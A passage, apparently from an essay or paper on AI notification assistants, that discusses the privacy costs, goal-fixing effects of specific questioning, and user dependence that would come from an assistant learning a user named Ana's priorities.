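This approach also takes more personal data. A classifier can recognise a cancelled flight from the notification alone. To work out what the cancellation means for Ana, the assistant needs her calendar, her travel plans and some idea of who is expecting her. It would also learn about her sister and colleagues, who never agreed to be part of her profile. Running the assistant on the phone would reduce the privacy risk, but anyone who gained access to the phone would find an unusually clear account of her life.

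Stating a goal can also change it. Dennett imagines someone who asks for baked beans and is asked how many. He observes that language often forces us to be more specific than our wants are, and that once we have named something, we acquire an interest in getting exactly that. An interviewer that keeps asking until every answer is specific could have this effect on Ana. If it asks her how long a family message may wait while she is working, she might say ten minutes because the question calls for a number. The phone would then enforce a limit she had made up on the spot. She should be able to answer "it depends", and the assistant should treat a hasty answer as provisional until she has seen how it affects her day.

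Even an assistant that gets everything right could leave Ana more dependent on it. Prunkl warns that people who routinely hand decisions over to AI may lose the ability to make them. Losing practice at choosing which notification to read first would matter little in itself, but deciding whether work may interrupt dinner is part of deciding how to live. Changing phones also becomes harder as the assistant learns her goals, because she would have to explain them again. An operator could reduce that dependence by letting her take her list of goals, in her own words, to a competitor's phone.
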